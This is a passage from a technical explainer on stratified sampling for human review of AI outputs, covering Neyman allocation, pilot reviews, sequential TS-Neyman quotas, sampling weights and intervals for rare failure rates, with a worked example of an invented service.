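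According to *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), equal quotas for two classes are optimal only if *N*ₕ*S*ₕ is the same for both, and proportional quotas only if *S*ₕ is. When failures are rare, equal quotas are therefore optimal only if a stratum ten times as large as the other has a hundredth of its failure rate. The low-risk stratum is ten times the size of the medium-risk one but has a twentieth of its failure rate, so equal quotas give it too few reviews. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), on human audits of model answers, describes the same problem: when most outputs fall into one or two confidence strata, equal quotas can put too many reviews into the small strata and too few into the large ones.

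Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, measured the loss from equal quotas in two simulations that resemble a safety review. The first had five strata, ranging in size from 50,000 items to 1,000, with error rates rising from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest. With budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels, equal quotas gave a mean squared error (the same as the variance when an estimate is unbiased) 36% to 49% higher than Neyman quotas based on the true rates. The corresponding figure for the invented service is 37%.

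The second simulation used real online comments, sorted into five equal groups by the confidence of a classifier that sometimes mislabelled them. The classifier's error rate was 31.2% in the least confident group and 2.1% in the most confident, but equal quotas were only 1% to 21% worse than Neyman quotas. Neyman quotas depend on standard deviations, and a fifteenfold difference in error rates is only about a threefold difference in standard deviations. Because the groups were the same size, equal quotas were also proportional to group size.

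Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend starting with proportional quotas in strata formed from automatic scores. They replayed evaluations of language models on three sets of human preferences between responses, and on 19 systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. Non-proportional quotas brought sizeable gains in some of these collections and raised the error in others. The error rose when the automatic scores indicated high confidence, so the procedure assigned few labels to strata where people's verdicts varied a lot.

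That advice suits outcomes that are reasonably common. *S*ₕ is 0.5 when half the outputs fail and still 0.4 when a fifth do, so strata with quite different failure rates should have similar sampling rates. The advice suits rare failures less well. In the invented service, *S*ₕ differs by a factor of 18 between the low- and high-risk strata, and a team that kept to proportional quotas would lose nearly two thirds of the precision it could achieve with its budget. The danger that the researchers describe still remains, and it is worst in the low-risk stratum, where a classifier's confident mistakes do the most damage.

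One protection is to move the quotas closer to proportional ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* by adding 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, so that no stratum gets too few labels merely because a smaller model's uncertainty was low there. In tests on four benchmarks of academic and visual questions, the paper's method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling when 70 labels were used, and it needed 22.9% fewer labels on average across budgets.

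The standard deviation of a yes-or-no verdict is at most 0.5, so with that offset no stratum is sampled at more than 1.7 times the rate of any other. This is a mild adjustment for exam questions that models often get wrong. In the invented service, the same offset would produce quotas of about 29, 195 and 1,775 and a standard error of 0.109, losing well over half of the gain from Neyman allocation. A team looking for rare failures could use a far smaller offset.

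### When some reviews take longer

So far every review has cost the same. In practice a suicide-prevention specialist may need twenty minutes for a difficult conversation, while a harmless request for a recipe takes a moment. If a review in stratum *h* costs *c*ₕ and the whole budget is *C*, the same derivation with a constraint on total cost gives

*n*ₕ = *C* × (*N*ₕ*S*ₕ/√*c*ₕ) / Σ *N*ⱼ*S*ⱼ√*c*ⱼ

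Wright (2019), in *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints*, states this result and notes that it reduces to Neyman's when all costs are equal. Because of the square root, a stratum whose reviews take four times as long should have its sampling rate halved relative to the others, rather than quartered. Averaged over all outputs in the stratum, reviewed or not, it still uses twice as much review time as it would if its reviews were as quick as the others.

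Suppose a high-risk review takes 20 minutes, any other review takes 5, and the team has 10,000 minutes, enough for 2,000 short reviews. The best quotas are 108 for the high-risk stratum and 483 and 1,085 for the other two, which give a standard error of 0.083 percentage points. If the team ignored the difference in review time and scaled down the original Neyman quotas to fit the available time, the standard error would be 0.086 percentage points, so a rough guess at review times is good enough for measuring prevalence.

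### Quotas that can't be used as they stand

The formula can produce quotas that no team could carry out. Wright (2017), in *Exact optimal sample allocation*, notes that the quotas are rarely whole numbers, that rounded quotas may no longer minimize the variance, and that a quota can exceed the number of units in its stratum.

In a service with a million outputs a week, a quota is unlikely to exceed the size of its stratum. The high-risk quota would reach the stratum's 10,000 outputs only if the whole budget were about 83,000 reviews. But a quota can easily be too large in a smaller audit. Suppose a team has 10,000 records of agents' actions and can review 2,000. Of these records, 100 are suspicious, with a failure rate of 50%, 900 are doubtful, with a rate of 5%, and the other 9,000 have a rate of 0.1%. Neyman's formula gives quotas of 188, 739 and 1,072 (2,000 in total before rounding),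 but there are only 100 suspicious records.

The team can fix this by reading all 100 and dividing the other 1,900 reviews between the two remaining strata by the same formula, which gives 775 and 1,125. If another quota were now too large, the team would read that stratum in full and repeat the calculation. Statistical offices used this procedure for years before Wesołowski and colleagues formally proved in 2021 that it gives the best quotas. In an artificial example with 20 strata of 1,000 units and a sample of 8,000, the procedure selected every unit in two strata in the first round and in one more stratum in each of the next two rounds, after which no remaining quota exceeded its stratum's size.

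Quotas can also be too small. Every stratum needs at least two reviews for the usual standard error, but many teams will want a higher minimum for reasons other than overall precision. Morikawa and colleagues caution that a design optimised for a single average can leave little budget for groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they recommend a minimum quota for each stratum. Much as with an oversized quota, the team sets any quota below the minimum to that minimum and divides the remaining budget among the other strata. When some strata hit a minimum and others a maximum, the team needs a method that handles both kinds of limit, such as the one in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* (2014).

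### Whole numbers

The problem of fractional sample sizes can be solved with the method used to divide the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives among 50 states, each of which must get at least one. Wright (2012) showed that dividing a sample among strata is the same problem, with *N*ₕ*S*ₕ in place of a state's population.

The team gives every stratum one review, then assigns the rest one at a time, always to the stratum where the next review would lower the variance most. That is the stratum with the largest value of *N*ₕ*S*ₕ/√(*k*(*k* + 1)), where *k* is the number of reviews it already has. Because this value shrinks as a stratum receives more reviews, choosing the largest each time produces the allocation that removes the most variance overall. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (Yang, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) describes free software for the method.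 By default, the software starts with two reviews in every stratum instead of one.

For the invented service, the exact method gives 242, 541 and 1,217, the same numbers as ordinary rounding. Rounding seems to do little harm in larger designs too. Wesołowski and colleagues compared rounded quotas with exact ones in artificial populations of 507 and 969 strata and found the variances practically indistinguishable.

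Rounding matters more when quotas are tiny and costs differ. Wright gives an example with three strata, costs of $4, $1 and $9 per unit, and a budget of $55. The formula gives 4.36, 3.91 and 3.74 units. Rounding gives four of each, which costs $56. The step-by-step method, with each claim divided by the square root of the cost, stops at 4, 4 and 3 units and spends $47. No sample costing $47 or less has a lower variance, but a sample of 4, 3 and 4 units costs exactly $55 and has a variance 15% lower. A team with expensive reviews and very small quotas should therefore check a few neighbouring combinations by hand.

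### One overall rate or a rate for every domain?

Neyman allocation is best for estimating one number, the overall prevalence. If a team also has to report a failure rate for each harm domain, some of its quotas will be far too small. Suppose the high-risk stratum consists of 8,000 outputs about fraud, 1,500 about self-harm and 500 about biology, and 20% of each are failures. With the same *S*ₕ in all three, Neyman allocation divides the 242 high-risk reviews in proportion to size, so biology gets 12. The experts would find two or three failures there, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate for biology would be 11 percentage points.

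In 1988 Michael Bankier proposed a compromise called power allocation. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* gives his formula, in which the quotas are proportional to *X*ₕ^*q* × CVₕ. *X*ₕ measures the domain's size or importance, and CVₕ, the coefficient of variation, is *S*ₕ divided by the domain's average, here its failure rate. The team chooses the power *q*, usually between 0 and 1. If *X*ₕ is the number of failures in the domain and *q* is 1, the formula becomes Neyman's. Lower powers shift reviews towards small domains.

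When failure rates are equal, as in this example, the coefficient of variation cancels and each domain's quota is proportional to a power of its size. A power of 1 makes the quotas proportional to size, 0 makes them equal, and ½ gives the popular square-root allocation. The table shows each domain's quota, with the standard error of its failure rate in brackets, in percentage points. The medium- and low-risk quotas stay at 541 and 1,217.

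| Power | Fraud | Self-harm | Biology | Standard error of overall prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 194 (2.8) | 36 (6.6) | 12 (11.4) | 0.074 |
| ½ (square root) | 144 (3.3) | 62 (5.0) | 36 (6.4) | 0.075 |
| 0 (equal) | 81 (4.4) | 81 (4.3) | 80 (4.1) | 0.078 |

The square-root quotas nearly halve the error for biology. They barely affect the overall estimate because the high-risk stratum contributes only about an eighth of the overall variance. The overall estimate would lose more precision if the team divided all million outputs by domain and wanted a precise rate for each, since the extra reviews for small domains would have to come out of the low-risk stratum.

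Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, tested power allocation on a survey of 10,000 people in Switzerland's 26 cantons, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million. They scored each design by a weighted sum of the cantons' errors. When every canton counted equally, proportional quotas had 2.1 times the error of equal quotas. When cantons counted in proportion to their population, proportional quotas had 0.89 times the error of equal quotas, and the best power allocation had 0.79 times, the same as the best quotas a computer could find. Their estimates for small cantons also used data from the rest of the country, so a team that estimates each domain only from its own reviews would probably get different figures. But the result suggests that a single well-chosen power can reduce error nearly as much as a more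 elaborate optimisation.

A power is hard to explain to the people who will use the results, however, and many of them would rather name the precision they need. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (2023) shows how to turn such a target into a minimum quota. If the standard error of a domain's failure rate must be no more than *e*, the quota must be at least

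*S*ₕ² / (*e*² + *S*ₕ²/*N*ₕ)

With *S*ₕ² = 0.16 and a target of 5 percentage points, biology needs 57 reviews. The team sets these aside and divides the other 1,943 among the remaining strata by Neyman's formula. The overall standard error is still 0.074 percentage points to three decimals.

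## How can pilot reviews stand in for unknown failure rates?

Neyman's formula depends on the failure rate in each stratum, which is what the team set out to measure. The usual way round this is to review in two stages:

1. Draw a small random sample, called a pilot sample, from every stratum and have experts review it.
2. Take the failure rate *r*ₕ found in each pilot and estimate the standard deviation, *S*ₕ, as √(*r*ₕ(1 − *r*ₕ)).
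3. Put these estimates into Neyman's formula to get a quota for each stratum.
4. Subtract the pilot reviews from each quota and draw the rest at random from the outputs that nobody has read yet.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) reports that Sukhatme and Tang used a preliminary sample in 1975 to choose between proportional quotas and estimated Neyman quotas. It also cites Cai and Rafi's (2024) warning that a small pilot can be so noisy that estimated Neyman quotas do worse than balanced ones. This problem is much worse when failures are rare.

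### When the pilot finds no failures

Suppose the invented service reviews a pilot of 20 outputs from each stratum. On average, the experts would find 4 failures in the high-risk stratum, 0.2 in the medium-risk stratum and 0.01 in the low-risk stratum. In about four out of five such pilots, they would find no failures outside the high-risk stratum.

A failure rate of zero gives a standard deviation of zero and therefore a quota of zero, so all 1,940 remaining reviews would go to the high-risk stratum. The prevalence estimate would be about 0.20% instead of 0.335%, because it would treat two strata that hold 40% of the failures as if they had none. With the pilot's zeros in it, the usual formula would give a standard error of less than 0.01 percentage points, so the team would believe a badly wrong estimate was very precise.

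Twenty clean reviews are weak evidence that a stratum rarely fails, because a stratum that fails 14% of the time would still produce a clean pilot of 20 about once in twenty tries. Pseudocounts allow for this by adding a few imaginary verdicts to each pilot before the team calculates *S*ₕ. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* adds half a failure and half a success, so a clean pilot of 20 counts as a failure rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. The team uses the imaginary verdicts only to set the quotas, not to estimate prevalence.

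A minimum quota is a cruder protection. The table shows the quotas each rule would set after a pilot with 4, 0 and 0 failures. The standard errors are calculated as if the team had fixed these quotas in advance.

| Rule | High / medium / low, pilot included | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot rates as found | 1,960 / 20 / 20 | 0.49 |
| Minimum of 300 per stratum | 1,400 / 300 / 300 | 0.128 |
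| Pseudocounts of one half | 53 / 177 / 1,770 | 0.099 |
| Pseudocounts of one | 40 / 178 / 1,782 | 0.104 |
| True failure rates (Neyman) | 242 / 541 / 1,217 | 0.074 |

Both protections prevent the disaster, but neither produces quotas close to the best ones. With pseudocounts, the two strata with no pilot failures look equally risky, so the team divides reviews between them almost in proportion to size. The team can tell them apart only with a larger pilot. If it reviewed 200 outputs per stratum and found 40, 2 and 0 failures, pseudocounts of one half would give quotas of 200, 328 and 1,472 and a standard error of 0.077. That pilot would use 30% of the budget, but most of its reviews would have been needed anyway.

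### A test on toxic comments that a filter missed

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested pilot-based quotas on content moderation. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Taken literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, which is uninformative when most content is harmless. In their test, a filter based on ten keywords classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but removed only a third of the toxic ones.

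They therefore want platforms to report two other figures. One is the share of removed posts that deserved removal, since each wrongful removal interferes with freedom of expression. The other is recall, the share of all harmful posts that the system removed. Each harmful post the system misses may leave discriminatory content in view, which bears on the right to non-discrimination. The first figure is easy to estimate, because reviewers can sample the removed posts. Recall is harder to estimate, because it also depends on how many harmful posts are still on the site, which nobody knows.

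The test used about 1.7 million comments from news sites, which people had already labelled for toxicity. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which about 33,000 were toxic. Among the 1.64 million that remained, 4.1% were toxic, or about 67,000. Recall follows directly:

33,000 / (33,000 + 67,000) = 33%

In practice a platform would have to estimate the 4.1% prevalence. Wei and colleagues asked how many labels it would take to get a 95% confidence interval that extends no more than 20% of the prevalence on either side, which here is about 3.3% to 4.9%. That range corresponds to a recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. They hid the existing labels and revealed one each time the simulated reviewer read a comment. They formed strata from the scores of a classifier trained on other comments from the same source. Their pilot rule adds pseudocounts of one toxic and one harmless comment to each stratum's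 pilot.

| Design | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2,247 |
| Simple word-based classifier, 8 equal-count bins, pilot of 50 in each | 1,242 |
| RoBERTa (a pretrained language model), same bins and pilot | 940 |
| RoBERTa, bins and quotas chosen with the true labels | 353 |

The paper reports that stratified sampling can cut the number of labels needed by up to half, though the 940 labels in its detailed results are 58% fewer than a random sample would need. The worst choices of bins and quotas did no better than random sampling. Quotas based on pilot reviews needed fewer labels than equal quotas.

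Too many strata wasted labels, because every stratum needs its own pilot. Eight pilots of 50 take 400 labels, more than the 353 that the ideal design needs in total. When a pilot is larger than the stratum's best quota, the extra labels add little. The best pilot size also depends on prevalence. When Wei and colleagues redefined toxicity so that fewer comments counted, larger pilots helped because small ones could not measure the variation. Extra strata did not help, because they made each pilot smaller.

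Equal-count bins beat equal-width bins here, the opposite of the result for the invented service. A likely reason is that toxic comments are much more common here than failures are in the invented service. With eight equal-count bins, the top bin holds an eighth of the comments, about three times the total number of toxic comments. In the invented service, the top bin would hold 125,000 outputs, about 37 times the number of failures, so even with a perfect classifier it would mix the failures with a large number of safe outputs.

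The researchers also applied the method to a month of comments from six Reddit forums, where one person labelled 400 comments per forum for personal attacks. The classifier had been trained on a different forum. They calculated that stratification would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, less than in the first test. Estimated recall ranged from 10% on a politics forum to 84% on a legal advice forum. These recall figures are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that moderators were right every time they removed a comment.

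### Updating the quotas after every review

A two-stage design sets its quotas once, from the pilot results, and can't correct them in the second stage if the pilot was misleading. Sequential allocation recalculates after each review. The simplest version is a greedy rule that always takes the next output from the stratum where a review is expected to reduce variance the most, based on current estimates. But this rule can stop sampling a stratum after a few reviews that find no failures and never return to it.

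*TS-Neyman* (June 2026), by Morikawa and colleagues, avoids this by adding randomness. TS stands for Thompson sampling, a general method for learning while making decisions, in which each decision follows a random draw from the current range of plausible values. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Review a few outputs, at least two, from every stratum.
2. For each stratum, draw a plausible variance σ̃² at random, using the formula below.
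3. Give each stratum the score *N*ₕ²σ̃²/(*n*ₕ(*n*ₕ + 1)), where *n*ₕ is the number of reviews it has had. Up to a constant, this is how much one more review would reduce the variance if the drawn value were true.
4. Review one random output from the stratum with the highest score, and update that stratum's figures.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget is gone, then calculate the ordinary stratified estimate.

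The random draw in step 2 is

σ̃² = (ν₀*s*₀² + (*n*ₕ − 1)*s*ₕ²) / χ²

Here *s*ₕ² is the variance of the verdicts so far, and χ² is a random number from the chi-square distribution with ν₀ + *n*ₕ − 1 degrees of freedom. χ² averages ν₀ + *n*ₕ − 1, and its relative spread narrows as the stratum gets more reviews. The constants ν₀ and *s*₀² are a starting guess and serve as pseudocounts.

Suppose pilots of 20 have again found 4, 0 and 0 failures, and the team starts with ν₀ = 1 and *s*₀² = 0.01. Typical scores are about 38,000 for the high-risk stratum, 10,000 for the medium-risk one and 960,000 for the low-risk one. The next review goes to the low-risk stratum, which a greedy rule would have scored as zero. As clean reviews accumulate there, its score falls and later reviews go to the other strata.

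Morikawa and colleagues proved that, as the number of reviews grows, each stratum's share of the reviews converges to its share under Neyman allocation. The variance converges to the lowest achievable, so not knowing the failure rates at the start does not increase it in the long run. The proof assumes that the number of strata is fixed, that verdicts vary within every stratum, and that each verdict arrives before the next draw.

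These results hold in the limit, and a weekly budget of 2,000 may be far from it when failures are very rare. If the experts find no low-risk failures, the number of reviews that stratum gets depends only on the starting guess. In a rough calculation that uses typical draws instead of random ones, the low-risk stratum gets about 480 reviews under the guess above and about 1,170 under ν₀ = 2 and *s*₀² = 0.25, compared with Neyman's quota of 1,217. The starting guess made little difference in the published tests, but the lowest error rate in any of their strata was about 2%, forty times that of the low-risk stratum here.

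In those tests, the algorithm performed almost as well as the best quotas. The table shows results for the online comments sorted by a classifier's confidence. Each figure is the mean squared error divided by that of Neyman quotas based on the true rates.

| Labels | TS-Neyman | Two-stage | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 8.3 | 17.2 |
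| 2,000 | 1.08 | 15.7 | 33.6 |

The two-stage and greedy rules fall further behind as the budget grows because once they stop sampling a stratum, the error in its estimate remains however many labels the others receive. With 2,000 labels, the best quota for the fifth of the comments with the lowest confidence was 703. On average, TS-Neyman gave that stratum 695 labels and the greedy rule gave it 1,506. In the simulation with error rates from 2% to 35%, TS-Neyman's error was 0.99 to 1.14 times the error under the best quotas, while the two-stage design's was 3.8 to 38 times.

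This comparison is harsh on two-stage designs, because the one tested put raw estimates from a very small pilot into Neyman's formula. Morikawa and colleagues did not test a version with pseudocounts, which would have prevented the zero quotas. They also found that when outcomes could take many values rather than just two, the greedy rule did nearly as well as the best quotas if it started with five labels per stratum instead of two. A safety team can't rely on that result, because five reviews will usually miss a rare failure.

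Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) found a similar pattern with a different sequential method in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*. They divided human answers among 68 survey questions and used a language model's predictions to reduce the number needed. Their adaptive rule adds a safety margin to each question's estimated standard deviation and shrinks the margin as answers arrive. With a budget of 1,000 answers, the rule's total error was 3.9% above the minimum, compared with 10.6% for equal quotas and 127.6% for a greedy rule. A pilot design's error was 19.7% above the minimum because its pilot gave each question only about six answers. In a simulation where the questions were nearly equally difficult, however, equal quotas did better, with an error 2.2% above the minimum compared with 6.2% for the adaptive rule.

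Updating quotas after every verdict is awkward when twenty clinicians are working in parallel. The method of Ye and colleagues can also update them between batches, such as daily review queues. Morikawa and colleagues say that batches and delayed verdicts could disrupt their own algorithm's early choices.

### Why pooling pilot and later reviews can bias the estimate

After the second stage, a team can estimate a stratum's failure rate by pooling all its reviews and taking the average. This average can be biased if the pilot's result determined the size of the later sample, but it is fine if the team fixed both sample sizes in advance.

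Take the medium-risk stratum, with a true failure rate of 1% and a pilot of 20. Suppose the team reviews 20 more outputs if the pilot is clean and 180 more if it contains a failure. A clean pilot, which is an underestimate, makes up half of the final sample. A pilot with a failure is an overestimate of at least 5%, but it makes up only a tenth of the final sample. The low results therefore keep more weight than the high ones:

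| Pilot result | Chance | Average pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 81.8% | 0.50% |
| At least one failure | 18.2% | 1.45% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.67% |

On average, the team would report a failure rate of 0.67% for a stratum that fails 1% of the time. The average estimate is also too low whenever a higher failure rate in the pilot leads to a larger later sample, as it does under Neyman allocation when failures are rare.

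The standard remedy counts the pilot outputs only for themselves and lets the later sample stand for everything else in the stratum. If a pilot of *m* outputs contains *X* failures, and the later sample has a failure rate of *r*, the estimate for a stratum of *N* outputs is

(*X* + (*N* − *m*) × *r*) / *N*

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a short proof that this estimate is unbiased. Whatever its size, the later sample is drawn at random from the outputs left after the pilot, so its failure rate matches theirs on average, regardless of what the pilot found. This requires some later reviews in every stratum, even one whose pilot already exceeded its quota.

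The drawback is that this estimate hardly uses the pilot. In a stratum of 90,000 outputs, a pilot of 20 has a weight of only 20 in 90,000. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu and colleagues measured the resulting loss with a pilot that took a fifth of the budget. Even when the final quotas were proportional, the estimate had about 19% more mean squared error than a single-stage sample of the same total size.

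They also tested a weighted average of the pilot's failure rate and the estimate above, with the weight chosen before anyone sees the pilot's results. Both parts are unbiased and the weight can't depend on the results, so the average is unbiased too. With proportional quotas, it recovered the whole 19%.

However, biased estimates were sometimes more accurate than unbiased ones. Liu and colleagues used pilots of about five labels per stratum to set quotas for 19 systems that answered questions with citations, then compared the results with single-stage proportional sampling. Pooling reduced the mean squared error for 14 systems, while the compromise reduced it for one and the standard remedy for none. But pooling had a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points, and its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. A team that publishes a failure rate with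 an interval, or compares it with a limit, should probably accept a larger mean squared error to avoid this bias and unreliable intervals.

TS-Neyman also pools all its reviews. Its guarantee means that any bias disappears in the long run, and Morikawa and colleagues found almost none in simulations with bell-shaped and uniform outcomes. When failures are rare, however, the sample variance rises with the sample average. That doesn't tend to happen in bell-shaped or uniform data, so those simulations are weak evidence about the bias in a safety review.

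A service that reviews outputs every week can avoid the problem by using earlier weeks as the pilot. The quotas then don't depend on any of this week's verdicts, so the team can pool all of this week's reviews. Four weeks at Neyman's quota would give nearly 5,000 low-risk reviews, including two or three failures, which is far more informative than a pilot of 20. If the model has changed since then, the quotas may be poor, but the estimate will still be unbiased.

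### Can a team use unequal quotas without a pilot?

Some teams get only one round of labelling, for example when they send a single batch to an outside contractor. They can't run a pilot, so unequal quotas are arguably impractical for them. Proportional quotas need no estimate of *S*ₕ, which is one reason Liu and colleagues recommend them as a starting point.

When failures are common, the evidence suggests that quotas based on a pilot review improve little on proportional ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated audits of a model that answered 80.5% of its exam questions correctly, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points under proportional quotas and 2.41 under Neyman quotas based on the true rates, so a pilot to estimate those rates could hardly have been worth the effort. In the eight comparisons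 that Liu and colleagues ran on human preferences between responses, pilot-based quotas with pooling never clearly beat proportional ones and sometimes raised the mean squared error by more than half.

For rare failures, the invented service gives a different answer. A team without a pilot can still guess the failure rates, and the guess doesn't have to be good:

| Guessed rates (high, medium, low) | Quotas | Standard error (percentage points) |
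|---|---|---|
| 20%, 1%, 0.05% (correct) | 242 / 541 / 1,217 | 0.074 |
| 10%, 1%, 0.1% | 149 / 443 / 1,408 | 0.076 |
| 40%, 1%, 0.01% | 429 / 784 / 787 | 0.081 |
| 4%, 1%, 0.25% | 70 / 321 / 1,609 | 0.085 |
| None (proportional quotas) | 20 / 180 / 1,800 | 0.121 |

Even with two of the three rates wrong by a factor of five, the guess keeps about three quarters of the gain over proportional quotas, because the square root in Neyman's formula reduces a fivefold error in a rate to little more than a twofold error in *S*ₕ. The argument against unequal quotas in a single round is therefore an argument against pilots.

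If a team guesses far too low a failure rate for a large stratum, that stratum gets too few reviews, and the estimate can still be worse than one from random sampling. Fogliato and colleagues saw a similar failure on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs. Neyman allocation gave too few labels to images predicted to be almost certainly correct, although the results there varied considerably. When in doubt, a team should guess high for its largest stratum.

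## How are reviewed cases reweighted to describe all outputs?

Suppose the hypothetical service uses the Neyman quotas for a week. The experts find 50 failures in 242 high-risk reviews, 5 in 541 medium-risk reviews and 1 in 1,217 low-risk reviews. In total, 56 of the 2,000 reviewed outputs are failures, or 2.8%. This is about eight times the true prevalence because the experts read a far larger fraction of the high-risk stratum than of the low-risk one. The team corrects for this with sampling weights.

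### Inclusion probabilities and sampling weights

An output's inclusion probability is the chance, fixed by the design, that the team draws it for review. Every output in a stratum has the same inclusion probability, *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ, which is the stratum's quota divided by its size. A reviewed output's sampling weight is one divided by its inclusion probability, and it is the number of outputs that the reviewed one represents.

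| Stratum | Reviews | Inclusion probability | Sampling weight | Failures found | Failures represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 242 | 2.42% | 41.3 | 50 | 2,066.1 |
| Medium risk | 541 | 0.601% | 166.4 | 5 | 831.8 |
| Low risk | 1,217 | 0.135% | 739.5 | 1 | 739.5 |
| All | 2,000 | | | 56 | 3,637.4 |

Dividing 3,637.4 by a million gives an estimated prevalence of 0.364%, compared with a true value of 0.335%. As a check on the arithmetic, the weights of all 2,000 reviewed outputs should add up to a million.

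The last column uses a formula that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) gives it in general form. For prevalence it becomes

(1/*N*) × Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the reviewed outputs, *y*ᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, πᵢ is the output's inclusion probability, and *N* is the number of outputs in the frame.

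The stratified estimate, which multiplies each stratum's failure rate by its share of all outputs, gives the same answer as the Horvitz-Thompson formula. Every output in stratum *h* has the same chance of selection, πᵢ = *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ, so the formula's sum over that stratum is the number of failures in the sample times *N*ₕ/*n*ₕ. This equals *N*ₕ times the sample's failure rate, and dividing by *N* turns *N*ₕ into the stratum's share. The Horvitz-Thompson formula is more general only because it also works when outputs in the same stratum have different chances of selection.

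### Why poor strata don't bias the estimate

Let *I*ᵢ be 1 if the team draws output *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then a sum over every output in the frame, in which only the *I*ᵢ are random. The average value of *I*ᵢ over repeated samples is πᵢ, so the average of the estimate is

(1/*N*) × Σ πᵢ*y*ᵢ/πᵢ = (1/*N*) × Σ *y*ᵢ = *p*

In the proof, the inclusion probabilities cancel whatever their values, and the risk score doesn't appear. The proof requires only that every output had some chance of selection, that the team divides by the selection probabilities it actually used, and that the quotas were fixed before the reviews. Quotas that depend on the same week's verdicts can bias a pooled estimate.

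A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise, as Wei and colleagues point out for content moderation, but can't bias it. If the invented service's classifier assigned scores at random, outputs in all three strata would fail at the same rate, 0.335%. With the same quotas, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be 0.151 percentage points, larger than the 0.129 of a simple random sample.

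### How much depends on one low-risk failure

The team calculates the standard error by putting the week's observed failure rates into the variance formula for a stratified estimate. The formula usually divides by *n*ₕ − 1 instead of *n*ₕ because the rates are themselves estimates. This gives a standard error of 0.087 percentage points. The normal (Wald) interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.19% to 0.53%. In theory, intervals calculated this way should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

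Nearly three quarters of the estimated variance comes from the low-risk stratum, where the experts found a single failure. That output represents about 740 others. If the sample had included a harmless output in its place, the estimate would have been 0.290%. With a second low-risk failure, the estimate would have been 0.438%, about 50% higher than with none.

Dobi and colleagues have the same difficulty at Pinterest, where a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's estimate for a rare violation. Their system flags such days automatically. They then relabel the same sample and send the most influential violations to policy experts before accepting the change as real. A team with human reviewers could similarly get a second opinion on every low-risk failure. It should also recheck some low-risk outputs that passed, because second opinions on failures alone can only lower the estimate.

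Another response is to limit the weights. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) proposes raising the smallest inclusion probabilities to a chosen threshold before calculating the estimate, which shrinks the largest weights. This reduces the variance but introduces bias. If the invented service capped its weights at 300, its estimate would average 0.308% instead of 0.335%, but the typical error, including bias, would fall from 0.074 to 0.058 percentage points.

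The cap is a poor tradeoff for a team that wants to notice new problems, though it looks like a good one for a single week. It makes the estimate least sensitive to the outputs that the classifier already misjudges. If the low-risk failure rate doubled, the service would produce 450 more failures a week, but the capped estimate would rise by only about 180 on average.

### When a stratum yields no failures

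In about 54% of weeks, the experts will find no low-risk failures. The low-risk stratum then adds nothing to the estimated variance, as after a clean pilot. If the other results stay the same, finding no low-risk failures instead of one reduces the standard error from 0.087 to 0.045 percentage points and narrows the normal interval to between 0.20% and 0.38%, so the estimate appears almost twice as precise.

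That interval happens to contain the true prevalence, but intervals from other weeks often don't. In weeks without a low-risk failure, the normal interval contains the true value only about 77% of the time. Over all weeks, it does so about 87% of the time, below the nominal 95%. Almost every interval that misses lies entirely below the true value, and underestimating prevalence is the worse error for a safety team.

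Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a similar shortfall when they simulated small tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval for large samples.) With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. When a model got every question right or every question wrong, the interval had zero width.

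Stratifying doesn't solve this. *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) gives an example with two equal strata in which 99% of values are slightly above one half and 1% are zero, so the average is exactly one half. With 50 draws from each stratum, more than a third of samples would contain no zeros. Every value in such a sample is the same, so the standard stratified test would give complete confidence that the average is above one half. Samples of outputs that rarely fail can mislead in the same way.

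#### The rule of three

For a single stratum with no failures there is a simple remedy. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean reviews in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

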